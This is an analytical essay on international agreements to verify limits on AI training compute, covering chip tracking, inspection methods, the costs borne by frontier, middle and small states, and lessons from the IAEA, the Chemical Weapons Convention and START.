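# Who gains and who loses from international verification of AI training, and whether a regime can hold when a major power loses

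## What a verified limit on AI training would involve

An AI training regime is an international agreement that limits AI training runs above a set size, or requires states to declare them, together with the bodies and procedures that apply it. Researchers have proposed such regimes in response to dangers that no government can stop at its own border, such as AI systems that make weapons of mass destruction easier to build or that escape human control. Rival powers can share an interest in avoiding these dangers, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a country that restrains itself while others carry on may fall behind. The proposals therefore depend on verification, the means by which one party gets evidence that another is keeping to the agreement. Who would bear the burden of a regime, and whether it could survive if a major power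 lost from it, depend a good deal on what there is to check and where it is located.

### Training compute

A developer trains a model by adjusting its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, against a very large body of data until the outputs are good enough. All of this is arithmetic. Training compute is the total amount of it, and the usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. (FLOP/s, with the extra letter, measures how fast a chip works.) The total for a run is a product of four quantities:

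training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed the run achieves × time

The H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit for counting AI hardware, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of peak for 90 days would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). A single H100 at the same pace would need nearly 2,500 years, so nobody can do a training run of this size on a few machines. Frontier training compute has also roughly doubled every six months over the past decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists.

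The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI hardware. They also need electricity, cooling and a building. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia, China, with computing power equal to about 81,000 H100 chips, 170 megawatts of power for the machines, and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the site's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

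People who design agreements favour compute because it is much easier to control than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count, and only a few companies can make the best ones. But a developer might link several smaller data centres and train across all of them. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that this will work with little loss of efficiency. If it does, a regime would have to cover small sites as well as giant ones.

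### What a threshold would require of a state

The mildest rule would require developers to declare every training run above a threshold, without restricting what a state could train. In the version the UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines, a developer notifies its own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing confirms the notification before granting access. A state would need a law that binds its developers and cloud companies, an office to receive the notices, and a way to cover government laboratories, which do not always rent their computers.

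The rule "train nothing above a threshold" goes further, because the state must then stop runs that its companies or armed forces want. A regime can combine the two rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. This cap is strict enough that the run in the example above would exceed it about thirtyfold, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took around 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would also exceed it.

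Where to set the compute threshold is a matter of judgement, because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. Better algorithms and data also let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year, so a fixed threshold gradually permits more capable models. Negotiators can lower it, but Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that more actors can then break the rule, which makes enforcement harder. Even perfect proof that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations would not show whether the model is safe, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

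### How other states could check

A verifier would have to establish that operators use large clusters as they declare, and that nobody is using a large cluster without declaring it. The second is harder to support because it is a negative claim. The methods are counting chips, reading records of what the chips did, inspecting sites in person, and gathering intelligence.

A regime would first have to count AI chips, because every other step depends on knowing where they are. This looks feasible for new chips because, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe, very few companies can make them or their key components. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A regime could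 therefore track each new chip from the factory to the rack. Growth in computing power would also reduce the share held in older, untracked chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity kept growing at that pace, chips made after tracking began would account for 60% of the world's AI computing power after one year (1 − 1/2.5) and 84% after two.

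The problem is older chips whose owners are unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten report a worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Their share of the total would shrink every year, but ten thousand good chips are enough for the training run worked out above.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips are being used for. The same hardware can train a new model or run a finished one for users (inference), and most proposals would leave much of the inference unrestricted. Evidence could come from logs that the chips produce, taps on the cables between chips, or power meters. Inspectors can also repeat part of a declared training run on a trusted computer and compare the results. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*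 (2026) raises the possibility that an operator could disguise a forbidden workload so that the classification software labels it as permitted.

Inspections by people are the most familiar tool. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a place it suspects. Inspectors could also interview staff, since a large run involves many people who would often know about a violation, and any of them might disclose it.

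Intelligence, unlike all of these, needs no permission. Harack and colleagues call such methods unilateral, as opposed to cooperative ones in which the inspected state helps to prove its own compliance. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but might miss smaller ones. Inspectors could therefore rely on satellites to a fair extent to verify a rule aimed at very large training runs. They could not do so for a rule like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would forbid concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and would have to use chip tracking and informants instead.

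Harack and colleagues judge that states could not now verify rules about what a data centre computes, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the chip features and external devices until engineers have done a lot more work on them. Experts disagree more sharply about when mechanisms inside the hardware will be ready, with estimates reported by the UN Scientific Advisory Board ranging from two years to never. Some cruder checks could be ready sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods the United States could put in place within about a year, for its own export controls, to confirm where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. An agreement signed soon would therefore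 rest mostly on chip counts, human inspectors and intelligence, with weaker evidence about what each chip had computed.

### Where the computing is

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that about 72% of it has ended up there since 2022 and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Training is even more concentrated in these two countries, which account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models in a tally of notable models that the writer Dror Poleg updated in August 2026.

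The Chinese figure is the least certain of these. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese systems as a lower bound because much of the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing China had.

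A data centre's location is also a poor guide to who controls it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and customers anywhere can rent it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that the locations on its own map of the largest machines do not reliably show who controls them. A data centre in Malaysia might belong to a company from a second country and train a model for a company from a third, and an agreement would have to specify which of the three governments is responsible for the training run.

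With those cautions, states fall into four groups:

- The leading frontier state is the United States. Besides most of the chips, it hosts 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).
- The following frontier state is China. Its developers train models not far behind the American ones, on much less hardware. Its main domestic chip supplier is weak by comparison: Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.
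- Middle powers cannot match the frontier alone but have data centres or a key supplier. The Netherlands has ASML and South Korea has two of the three memory makers. Taiwan, whose statehood Beijing rejects, belongs here because of TSMC. Germany, Japan and France were once strong in supercomputing and now have marginal shares of AI clusters, as Epoch AI notes, while Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists Australia, Malaysia and Japan among the countries where developers plan data centres of several hundred megawatts.
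- Small states use AI that others make, usually over the internet. They would have little or nothing to declare.

Either frontier state could do more on its own than its share suggests. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. China's 10% is 1.7 million, or 170 times the cluster in the worked example, so China could go on training very large models outside a regime. The United States, with its larger share, could do so even more easily. The remaining 18% would also be ample if one government held it, but it is spread over many countries.

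### The argument

No AI training regime exists in December 2026. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and their presidents have since agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, whose account appears in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither step limits training. One argument for doubting that such a regime can form, or last, starts from the distribution of computing:

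1. The costs of verified limits fall mainly on frontier states, which own the chips that inspectors would examine and carry out the runs that the limits would stop.
2. The benefits, chiefly a lower risk of catastrophe, spread to all states, so a frontier state can lose on balance.
3. A state does not join or stay in a regime that leaves it worse off.
4. A training regime without the United States or China cannot do its job, since either could build what the other members had agreed not to build.

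Therefore a net loss for either the United States or China can prevent the regime or end it.

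## What verification costs, and which states bear each cost

The first premise of the argument is that the costs of verified limits fall mainly on frontier states. This is true of some costs and not of others. A country with a million chips needs far more inspection than a country with a thousand, but both need a law and an office to apply it. Five costs behave differently enough to keep apart:

- Direct costs are what the checks themselves take: devices, inspectors, refitted data centres, and the work that chips lose when monitoring slows them down. These grow with a state's computing.
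- Disclosure cost is the harm a state suffers when inspection reveals secrets beyond what compliance requires. It grows with how much a state has to hide, so a military cluster of a thousand chips may carry more of it than a much larger commercial one.
- Forgone gain is what a state gives up by obeying the limits. It grows with the training the state would otherwise have done above the threshold. A state whose data centres only run finished models loses little in this way, even if it has a lot of chips.
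- Administrative cost covers passing laws, staffing a national office, and collecting and filing reports. Most of it is roughly fixed per state.
- Loss of control over policy is a state's reduced freedom to decide what its developers may train, what its chips may do and who may buy them. Every member gives up some of this freedom, but a state with many chips gives up choices it could have used straight away.

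The mix of costs depends on the rule. A duty to declare large training runs leads to almost no forgone gain, but it still imposes the other four costs.

### Fixed and proportional burdens

Take two invented states. Each needs an office that costs $2 million a year, and monitoring costs $300 a year for each chip, which is 1% of a $30,000 purchase price. (Both figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.) Each state's bill is then:

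annual cost = $2 million + $300 × number of chips

| | Large state | Small state |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 12 million | 1,000 |
| Government budget | $5 trillion | $500 million |
| Office | $2 million | $2 million |
| Monitoring | $3.6 billion | $300,000 |
| Total | $3.602 billion | $2.3 million |
| Office as a share of the budget | 0.00004% | 0.4% |
| Total as a share of the budget | 0.07% | 0.46% |

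The large state pays about 1,600 times as much in total, but the small state spends a share of its budget more than six times as large. The office accounts for 87% of the small state's verification spending. A cheaper office or more expensive monitoring would narrow the gap in budget shares.

A regime could spare small states most of this burden by exempting them, or by asking states without large clusters for a one-page return each year. But exemptions leave gaps. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) want to exclude data centres with few AI chips to reduce the burden of compliance. They also warn that excluding sites with even hundreds or low thousands of chips may be hard if developers learn to train across many small sites, which is the case Harack and colleagues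 plan for. Baker and colleagues limit their design to operations with thousands of chips, and suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be more practical. At that level, most countries would have nothing to inspect. The number of states that carry a real burden therefore depends a lot on how well distributed training works, which nobody designing a regime can control.

### Who would pay for each part

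Baker and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the links between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They do not address which organisations should do the verifying, so readers have to infer who pays from who owns or runs each part.

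Chip owners would pay for the first layer, because the security features are part of the chip. Engineers can't fix most hardware flaws after manufacture, so owners might have to replace chips whose security features proved too weak. Baker and colleagues give the example of 4 million H100s, which would cost $120 billion to replace at $30,000 each. At the same price, replacing the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents would cost about $510 billion, roughly $370 billion of it in the United States and $50 billion in China. These estimates are high because newer chips provide more computing per dollar.

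A regime could also avoid most of this expense by requiring better security only in new chips. At the growth rate given earlier, those chips would hold most of the world's computing power within a year. Until then, evidence about the older chips would be weaker. Better security may also make chips slower. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that manufacturers are very hard to persuade to accept a loss of speed, but Baker and colleagues give no figure for that loss.

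Technicians can attach taps and sensors to existing chips, so the chips would not have to be replaced. Precise measurement might require one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices. One per server rack would be cheaper but leave more room for error. The most thorough taps would also require manufacturers to redesign the networking hardware around the chip. Baker and colleagues do not price any of these devices, but they estimate that keeping records of what users ask a model, so that a verifier can check them later, would cost around 0.01% as much as running the model.

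Harack and colleagues at Oxford propose a similar combination of special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified, which can run checks without exposing either side's secrets. In their summary they call for "major investments" without giving a figure.

The jointly trusted data centre is the only large cost that the inspected state need not bear. In the RAND version, the verifier supplies, secures and operates the machines, while the inspected state controls what information leaves the building. If the United States and China verified each other, each would pay for a cluster to check the other, but if an international body did the work, all its members could share the cost. The cluster can be small because it repeats only random samples of the declared work. A verifier that distrusts the other side's chips could emulate them in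 software on its own machines, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues put the overhead at about 10,000 times, which limits the method to very small tests.

Baker and colleagues call the three layers that rely on people relatively cheap, but give no total. Companies would lose some staff time. Employees might regularly visit an office the verifier controls, so that a whistleblower does not stand out. Sending everyone would be impractical at a firm such as TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees. Wages are not the main obstacle, since an hour each per year would come to about 50 working years, or 0.05% of the firm's labour.

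Whistleblower rewards need funding. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers $600 million in 2023, setting each reward at 10% to 30% of the fines the tip helped bring about. An AI regime could hardly count on fines when the violator is a government. States that already have strong intelligence agencies would pay for intelligence gathering, and others could rely on their findings. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country might trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States, since each has its own reasons to do so.

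Scher and Thiergart estimate how long individual mechanisms will take to be ready. The table gives a selection of these estimates, and its last column is inferred from who owns or operates the equipment.

| Mechanism | Time until ready | Who would bear most of the direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | Under 1 year | Chip owners and national offices |
| Counting chips on site | Under 1 year | Inspectorate and data centre operators |
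| Limits on data links between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Operators, and users whose work slows down |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a site | Under 2 years | Operators and inspectorate |
| Chips that are inefficient at training | 1–4 years | Chip designers, then buyers |
| Repeating parts of declared work | 1–5 years | Whoever supplies the trusted data centre |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer a signal | 2–4 years | Chip makers, then buyers |
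| Secure processors that monitor or restrict a chip | 2–5 years | Chip owners |

A simpler version of the last mechanism might be quicker. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip and reports the chip's location, and about another year to mass-produce and install it.

Limits on data links need only cheap hardware, but they can restrict legitimate uses of the chips. Operators would wire chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The groups could still answer text queries but could not efficiently join a large training run. Limits this strict might also block permitted work with images or video, though Scher and Thiergart do not put a percentage on the loss. A strict version of the RAND method for adding up a data centre's calculations would also reduce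 efficiency. It would stop developers from repeating calculations to save memory, which Baker and colleagues say would make training substantially less efficient, again without giving a number. The one performance figure Scher and Thiergart offer here is a 20% slowdown that a cheating state might accept in order to disguise training as something else, so it does not measure the effect of honest compliance.

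If monitoring slows computing, each state loses in proportion to the computing power it has. For example, if monitoring slowed all computing by a hypothetical 5%, the United States would lose the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s, more than a third of all the computing power in China.

States can also spend more on verification technology to disclose less, or disclose more to spend less. Inspectors could start checking what a data centre is doing now if its owner let them read the code, and Scher and Thiergart point out that such access can make up for technology that does not exist yet. A regime that began next year would therefore probably require little spending on equipment but intrusive inspections, while one that began after several years of engineering could cost more and reveal less. A state with few secrets might prefer the earlier regime, but a frontier state with military work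 in its data centres would have much more reason to wait.

Hardware mechanisms also affect who controls the chips. Some designs would make a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a licence, and in the strictest form an international regulator would approve each job before it ran. Baker and colleagues warn that an adversary could abuse this power. They describe a milder version in which the verifier sees every licence but cannot refuse one, and another in which several parties must agree before anyone can switch chips off. How much control a state loses therefore depends partly on the design, and a mechanism that only observes should be much easier for a major power to accept.

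### Companies, governments and foreign-owned data centres

In the United States, private companies own most of the chips, so they would pay first for refitting, lost computing time and staff visits. The government would pay for its own office, its inspectors abroad and its intelligence agencies. Companies would pass some of their costs on to customers, many of whom are in other countries, so foreign customers may bear part of the cost of verification in the United States.

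A company's loss can also differ from its country's. If an inspection leaked a trade secret from one American developer to another, the first company would be worse off, but the United States might not be. If a limit stopped a country's armed forces from training their own model, the country's loss would not appear in any company's accounts. An estimate of a country's loss based only on the industry's losses could therefore be too high or too low.

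The costs are hardest to separate by state when a foreign company owns the data centre. Suppose an American firm owns the Malaysian data centre in the earlier example. That firm would pay for the devices. The foreign developer renting the site would risk exposing its secrets and forgo any training that the limits ruled out. Malaysia would lose some rent and tax if the site became less useful. It would also have to admit inspectors to its territory and pass a law binding a company headquartered elsewhere.

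Baker and colleagues' proposal would need every state that hosts large-scale computing to take part, because a host could misuse the chips or rent them to someone who would. They suggest reporting duties to help decide whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a violation. A provider or host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation before an international verifier does, so failing to report it could count as a sign of complicity. The host would have more to police as the computing on its territory grows, even if none of its own developers trains anything. This is fair in that the host earns money from the site, but it could be a heavy duty for a middle power that has recently attracted several very large data centres and has few officials who understand them.

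Scher and Thiergart favour concentrating chips in fewer countries and buildings, because a verification regime would then need fewer governments to agree and fewer sites to secure. Owners could keep their chips, and users could still rent them over the internet. States hoping to host their own data centres would lose investment and some bargaining power.

Verification would also burden the states that make chips. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, and Scher and Thiergart propose placing inspectors and cameras in them and requiring them to register their output. A verifier that doesn't trust the hardware may also want to see a chip's design to rule out hidden functions. Taiwan would therefore face intrusive inspection of its most valuable industry even though it trains no frontier models. South Korea and the Netherlands might face similar inspection if the regime also covered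 memory chips and lithography equipment.

### Is verification cheap?

Verification equipment would probably add little to what the industry already spends. The Horinger data centre described earlier cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, so a monitoring device that cost $1,000 per chip would add 1.3%, and one that cost $7,900 would add 10%. Research on the devices has cost even less. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and a further $2–10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms. The exception is early replacement of chips, since $30,000 is 38% of the Horinger figure. Secure devices could also still turn out to be expensive, because nobody has yet built them at scale.

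The forgone gain could still be large. Under the draft agreement that bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the cluster of 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would reach the limit in about three days, and a developer who had planned to train for 90 days would have to stop there. The value of the other 87 days depends on what the model would have been able to do, which is much harder to price than a power meter. Scher and Thiergart assume that states might spend billions of dollars to get around verification. A state willing to spend that much must think that it loses at least as much by obeying the limits. This is an assumption about motives, not a measurement, but it suggests that the equipment may be among the smaller costs.

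There is no reliable estimate of what disclosure would cost either. The 0.01% figure for storing records covers the disks, not the consequences of a leak, and a single theft could give a rival a model that took months and a great deal of money to train. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures a government would guard its AI code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

The premise is therefore right about the total cost to the United States and China, mainly because of the two costs that nobody has measured. It is less accurate about who bears the forgone gain. Under a strict limit, a hospital in a small state would have to do without a more capable model that it might have rented from an American or Chinese company. The frontier state would lose the same use at home, as well as the sales and any military advantage.

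## Who pays and who is inspected under existing treaties

The United States and China would have the most to inspect under an AI training regime, but a treaty could still require other states to pay part of the cost. Negotiators of earlier treaties decided separately who would pay the inspectors, whom the inspectors would visit and who would direct them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are diverting civil nuclear material to weapons, gets more than half of its money for this work from five states that are not required to admit its inspectors.

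### How the IAEA divides its budget

The IAEA splits its regular budget in two. For 2026 the safeguards part, which pays for nuclear verification, comes to about €172 million, and all other programmes to about €267 million, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). (Members pay partly in euros and partly in dollars. These totals, and those below, follow the document in counting one dollar as one euro.)

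Each member has a base rate, which starts from its share of the United Nations budget. The UN calculates that share mainly from national income and lowers it for poorer countries. GZERO Media notes that this adjustment used to reduce China's fees, because its large economy is spread over so many people. The IAEA then multiplies the UN rate by about 0.962 to allow for the difference in membership. The exceptions are the United States, which pays 25% at the IAEA against 22% at the UN, and the 21 smallest payers, which stay at 0.001%. For most members the rest is one multiplication:

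safeguards charge = base rate × safeguards budget

South Korea's UN rate of 2.349% becomes a base rate of 2.260%, and 2.260% of €172.4 million is €3.9 million. The country tables in the IAEA's *Barème des quotes-parts pour les contributions des États Membres au budget ordinaire* (2025), the French edition of the same document, allow a comparison:

| | United States | China | South Korea | Fiji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
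| Base rate | 25.000% | 19.243% | 2.260% | 0.003% |
| Safeguards charge | €43.1 million | €33.2 million | €3.9 million | €5,173 |
| All IAEA charges | €109.8 million | €84.5 million | €9.9 million | €13,170 |
| Must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The formula does not include reactors or uranium. South Korea has a large nuclear industry and Fiji has none, but their charges differ only because of the UN scale.

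An AI inspectorate that copied this scale would charge the United States 25% of its costs, although the country has about 72% of the world's AI computing power. China would pay 19%, nearly twice its 10% share of computing power. All other states together would pay 56%, though they have 18% of the computing power. If the inspectorate charged by computing power, the American share of costs would almost triple and China's would fall by about half. States could therefore dispute which scale to use, although the sums are small compared with the cost of monitoring devices or forgone training.

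Until recently, the IAEA also gave poorer members partial relief from safeguards charges, an arrangement it calls shielding. Richer, "unshielded" members, of which there are now 32, made up the difference. If China still paid only half of its base rate, the unshielded members would have to pay another €16.6 million in total, including about €6.4 million from the United States.

In September 2000 the members agreed to phase this relief out. Their resolution, the IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (2000), set each shielded member's timetable by comparing its income per head with the average of the 15 richest members. Those above 20% of the average would lose their relief over 7 years, those between 11% and 20% over 12 years, and those below 11% over 17 years. The least developed countries got 25 years. The members froze the categories, so a country would keep its timetable however fast its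 economy grew. China was in the 17-year category with India and Kenya, and its relief ended only in 2024.

Very little is left of shielding, the discount some members get on their safeguards contributions. The 41 members in the last category pay 88% of their base rate, which saves them about €71,000 in total. The United States covers about €28,000 of that. On the present timetable, this discount should also end, in about 2032.

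China's position has changed most. In 2021 it paid 11.6% of the IAEA's regular budget and the United States paid 25.3%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2021). China's share has risen since then, partly because shielding ended but more because of the UN scale. The Japan Times (2024) reported that China's UN share would rise by 4.75 points to 20.004% for 2025–27. A scale based on income lags economic growth by a few years. AI computing can more than double in one year, so a scale based on chips would need much more frequent revision.

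Neither country gets extra votes for paying more. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members with one vote each. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that 13 of the seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22. Budget decisions need two-thirds of those voting in each body, so the largest payer can't block a budget by itself.

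Large payers have other ways to limit spending. Since the 1960s, the main Western contributors have consulted through the Geneva Group, which pressed UN agencies first to stop increasing their budgets in real terms and later not to raise them even for inflation. *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* (Shea 2006) describes how the group informally tells IAEA officials what it will accept while they are still drafting the budget. Formal votes therefore don't fully show who controls the inspectorate.

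### Whom the IAEA inspects

The duty to accept inspection comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party must sign an inspection agreement with the IAEA covering all nuclear material in all its nuclear activities. The five have no such duty and accept inspections only at civil sites they volunteer, under agreements known as voluntary offers. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory.

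Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, count some 800 IAEA inspectors and almost 3,000 field verification activities a year, covering about 180 countries. The inspected states bear costs that do not appear in the scale of assessment. Shea notes that plant operators share the cost of applying safeguards and may pass it on to their customers. The state sometimes bills the IAEA for installing the equipment, but not always.

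West Germany, Japan and Italy objected to the difference in treatment during the treaty negotiations. All three were building up civil nuclear industries and hoped to export. They feared that inspections would interrupt work and raise costs at their plants while their American and British competitors were not inspected. They also feared that inspectors, some of them citizens of rival countries, would take industrial secrets home.

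On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson said the United States was not asking other countries to accept safeguards it would refuse for itself. He offered to let the IAEA apply its safeguards to all US nuclear activities except those with direct significance for national security, and this offer became a formal agreement in 1980. Britain made a similar offer within days of Johnson's, and France, the Soviet Union and China followed in the 1980s.

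The American offer dealt better with the complaint about competition than with the one about spying. An American power company could now expect the same visits as a German one, at least on paper, but inspecting American plants did not make a German firm's secrets any safer. The offer did not settle the matter on its own. West Germany ratified the treaty only in 1975 and Japan in 1976, after further negotiation over how inspections would work.

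In practice, the burden on the United States has been light. The IAEA may choose which of the listed sites to inspect, and it has little reason to spend much there because inspections meant to show that a country is not building nuclear weapons reveal little about one that openly has them. Shea reports that the IAEA saved money by cutting back optional inspections, including those in nuclear-weapon states, and that voluntary contributions helped pay for some of those that remained.

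The NPT's inspection requirements fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear-weapon states pay most of the cost. Together they pay 54% of the safeguards charges in the 2026 tables. Japan, which must open its whole nuclear industry to inspection, pays 6.7%. Many states without nuclear weapons also received access to civil nuclear technology as part of the bargain.

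Unlike the NPT, an AI training regime would have to focus its inspections on the two strongest states, because they have the clusters that matter most. A voluntary offer of civil data centres would not be enough, since either government could then use military sites for training that the treaty forbade elsewhere. The NPT is therefore a better guide to sharing costs than to getting a major power to accept inspection.

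### Formally equal duties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no privileged class of members. According to Wasil and colleagues, its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), can send inspectors to any of the 193 members. A member that suspects another can request a challenge inspection. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and the inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification.

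Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the same legal duties but bear unequal burdens, because inspectors go where the chemicals are. For the first two decades, much of the inspectors' work was watching states destroy old weapons. Russia and the United States had declared by far the largest stocks. Russia finished destroying its stock in 2017, and the United States finished in 2023. Routine inspections now take place mainly at commercial plants, so they fall on countries with large chemical industries, such as China, India, Germany and the United States. Small states without such plants have little to inspect.

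The convention also divides costs differently from the IAEA. Members share the OPCW's regular budget, which covers inspections of industry, on the UN scale. But a state that possessed chemical weapons must pay to destroy them and to have the destruction verified, unless the organisation's Executive Council decides otherwise. Under a similar rule for AI, anyone who ran a very large cluster would pay for its inspection, and countries without one would pay only for a central office. This would spare small states the most, but the United States would pay a larger share than under the IAEA's method.

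Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention elect its 41-seat Executive Council, and the convention reserves some seats in each region for states with large chemical industries. The IAEA also reserves seats, but the states on the chemical weapons council are themselves open to inspection. They therefore have reason to want inspections that are effective in other countries and protect their own secrets.

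The START treaties, which limited American and Soviet (later Russian) strategic nuclear weapons, come closer to equality in practice as well as in law. Each side inspected the other with its own staff. The American agency trained inspectors, organised visits to Russian sites and escorted Russian inspectors around American ones. A joint commission settled disputes by consensus, so neither side could overrule the other. Of the arrangements described here, START is the most like an agreement between two frontier states. Other countries had no inspectors and no seat on the commission, although a nuclear war between the parties would have harmed them too.

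### Inspection and the right to object

A project that began at a 2026 hackathon on AI safety in the Global South coded 128 agreements from the arms control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. It sought to measure how each agreement distributed access (the authority to see and inspect), burden (the weight of reporting and compliance) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose closely together across the agreements, while recourse lagged behind both. Most agreements relied on declarations and consultation rather than strong verification.

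The link between access and burden is expected, because one party's right to inspect is usually another party's duty to admit inspectors and report. The result for recourse is more informative, because it suggests that negotiators who add inspections do not reliably add a procedure for states to dispute the inspectors' findings. This could matter a lot for AI, where the evidence about what a chip computed may be ambiguous for years.

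The coding records whether a mechanism exists, but not which states it applies to. The NPT looks mild on this measure even though it requires inspections of most members and exempts five. A hackathon also leaves little time for checking, so the pattern needs more careful study before anyone relies on it.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, used the same database but scored only 31 agreements, rating how intensive their verification was from 0 to 100. The score combines six variables, with the most weight on the number of verification mechanisms and how deep inspectors' access goes. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than treaties on less dangerous ones. The highest scores went to START I (58.7), its successor New START (56.8) and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (53.7), all between Washington and Moscow. The paper attributes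 these scores to political symmetry, since each side had the same reason and the same ability to demand strict checks. It also finds that agreements among many states produce weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons.

The hackathon project similarly found inspections and heavy obligations mostly in agreements between two parties, while larger agreements gave members more chance to consult and less power to inspect. The similarity between the two projects' findings is weaker evidence than it appears, because both used the same database and the Uppsala work was produced in a two-day sprint in April 2026.

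Some of the Uppsala scores are also hard to accept. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection process, scores 18.8, slightly more than the Antarctic Treaty, which lets inspectors enter any station in Antarctica. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran ranks fourth, at 48.8. Several powers negotiated that deal, but its inspections applied only to Iran. Symmetry may help explain why two rivals accept intrusive inspection, but the Iran deal suggests that stronger states can also get a weaker one to accept it in exchange for lifting sanctions. The United States and China could not so easily put that kind of pressure on each other.

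If the pattern holds, a government designing a regime to verify AI training faces a trade-off between wide membership and strong inspection rights. A treaty between the United States and China could have strict inspections and a fair procedure for disputes, because each side would insist on both. A treaty with 150 members might give most of them a seat, a vote and a right to complain, but no power to send inspectors.

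### Inspectorates that depend on a few payers

The IAEA was short of money in 2026 because its largest members were paying late. In June its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that the agency would not be able to meet its legal obligations if significant payments did not arrive soon. Carlson and Tilemann blame the United States and China, which together owe about 45% of the budget and have increasingly paid late. Carlson and Tilemann call the delays bullying, and contrast the two countries with Japan, South Korea and Australia, which pay in full and on time.

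The Congressional Research Service traces some late American payments to budget procedure, so not every late payment is an attempt to apply pressure. The US fiscal year starts in October while the IAEA's starts in January, and a deferral dating from the 1980s pushes 70% of the American contribution into the following year. The agency can plan around a delay that happens every year much more easily than one of unknown length.

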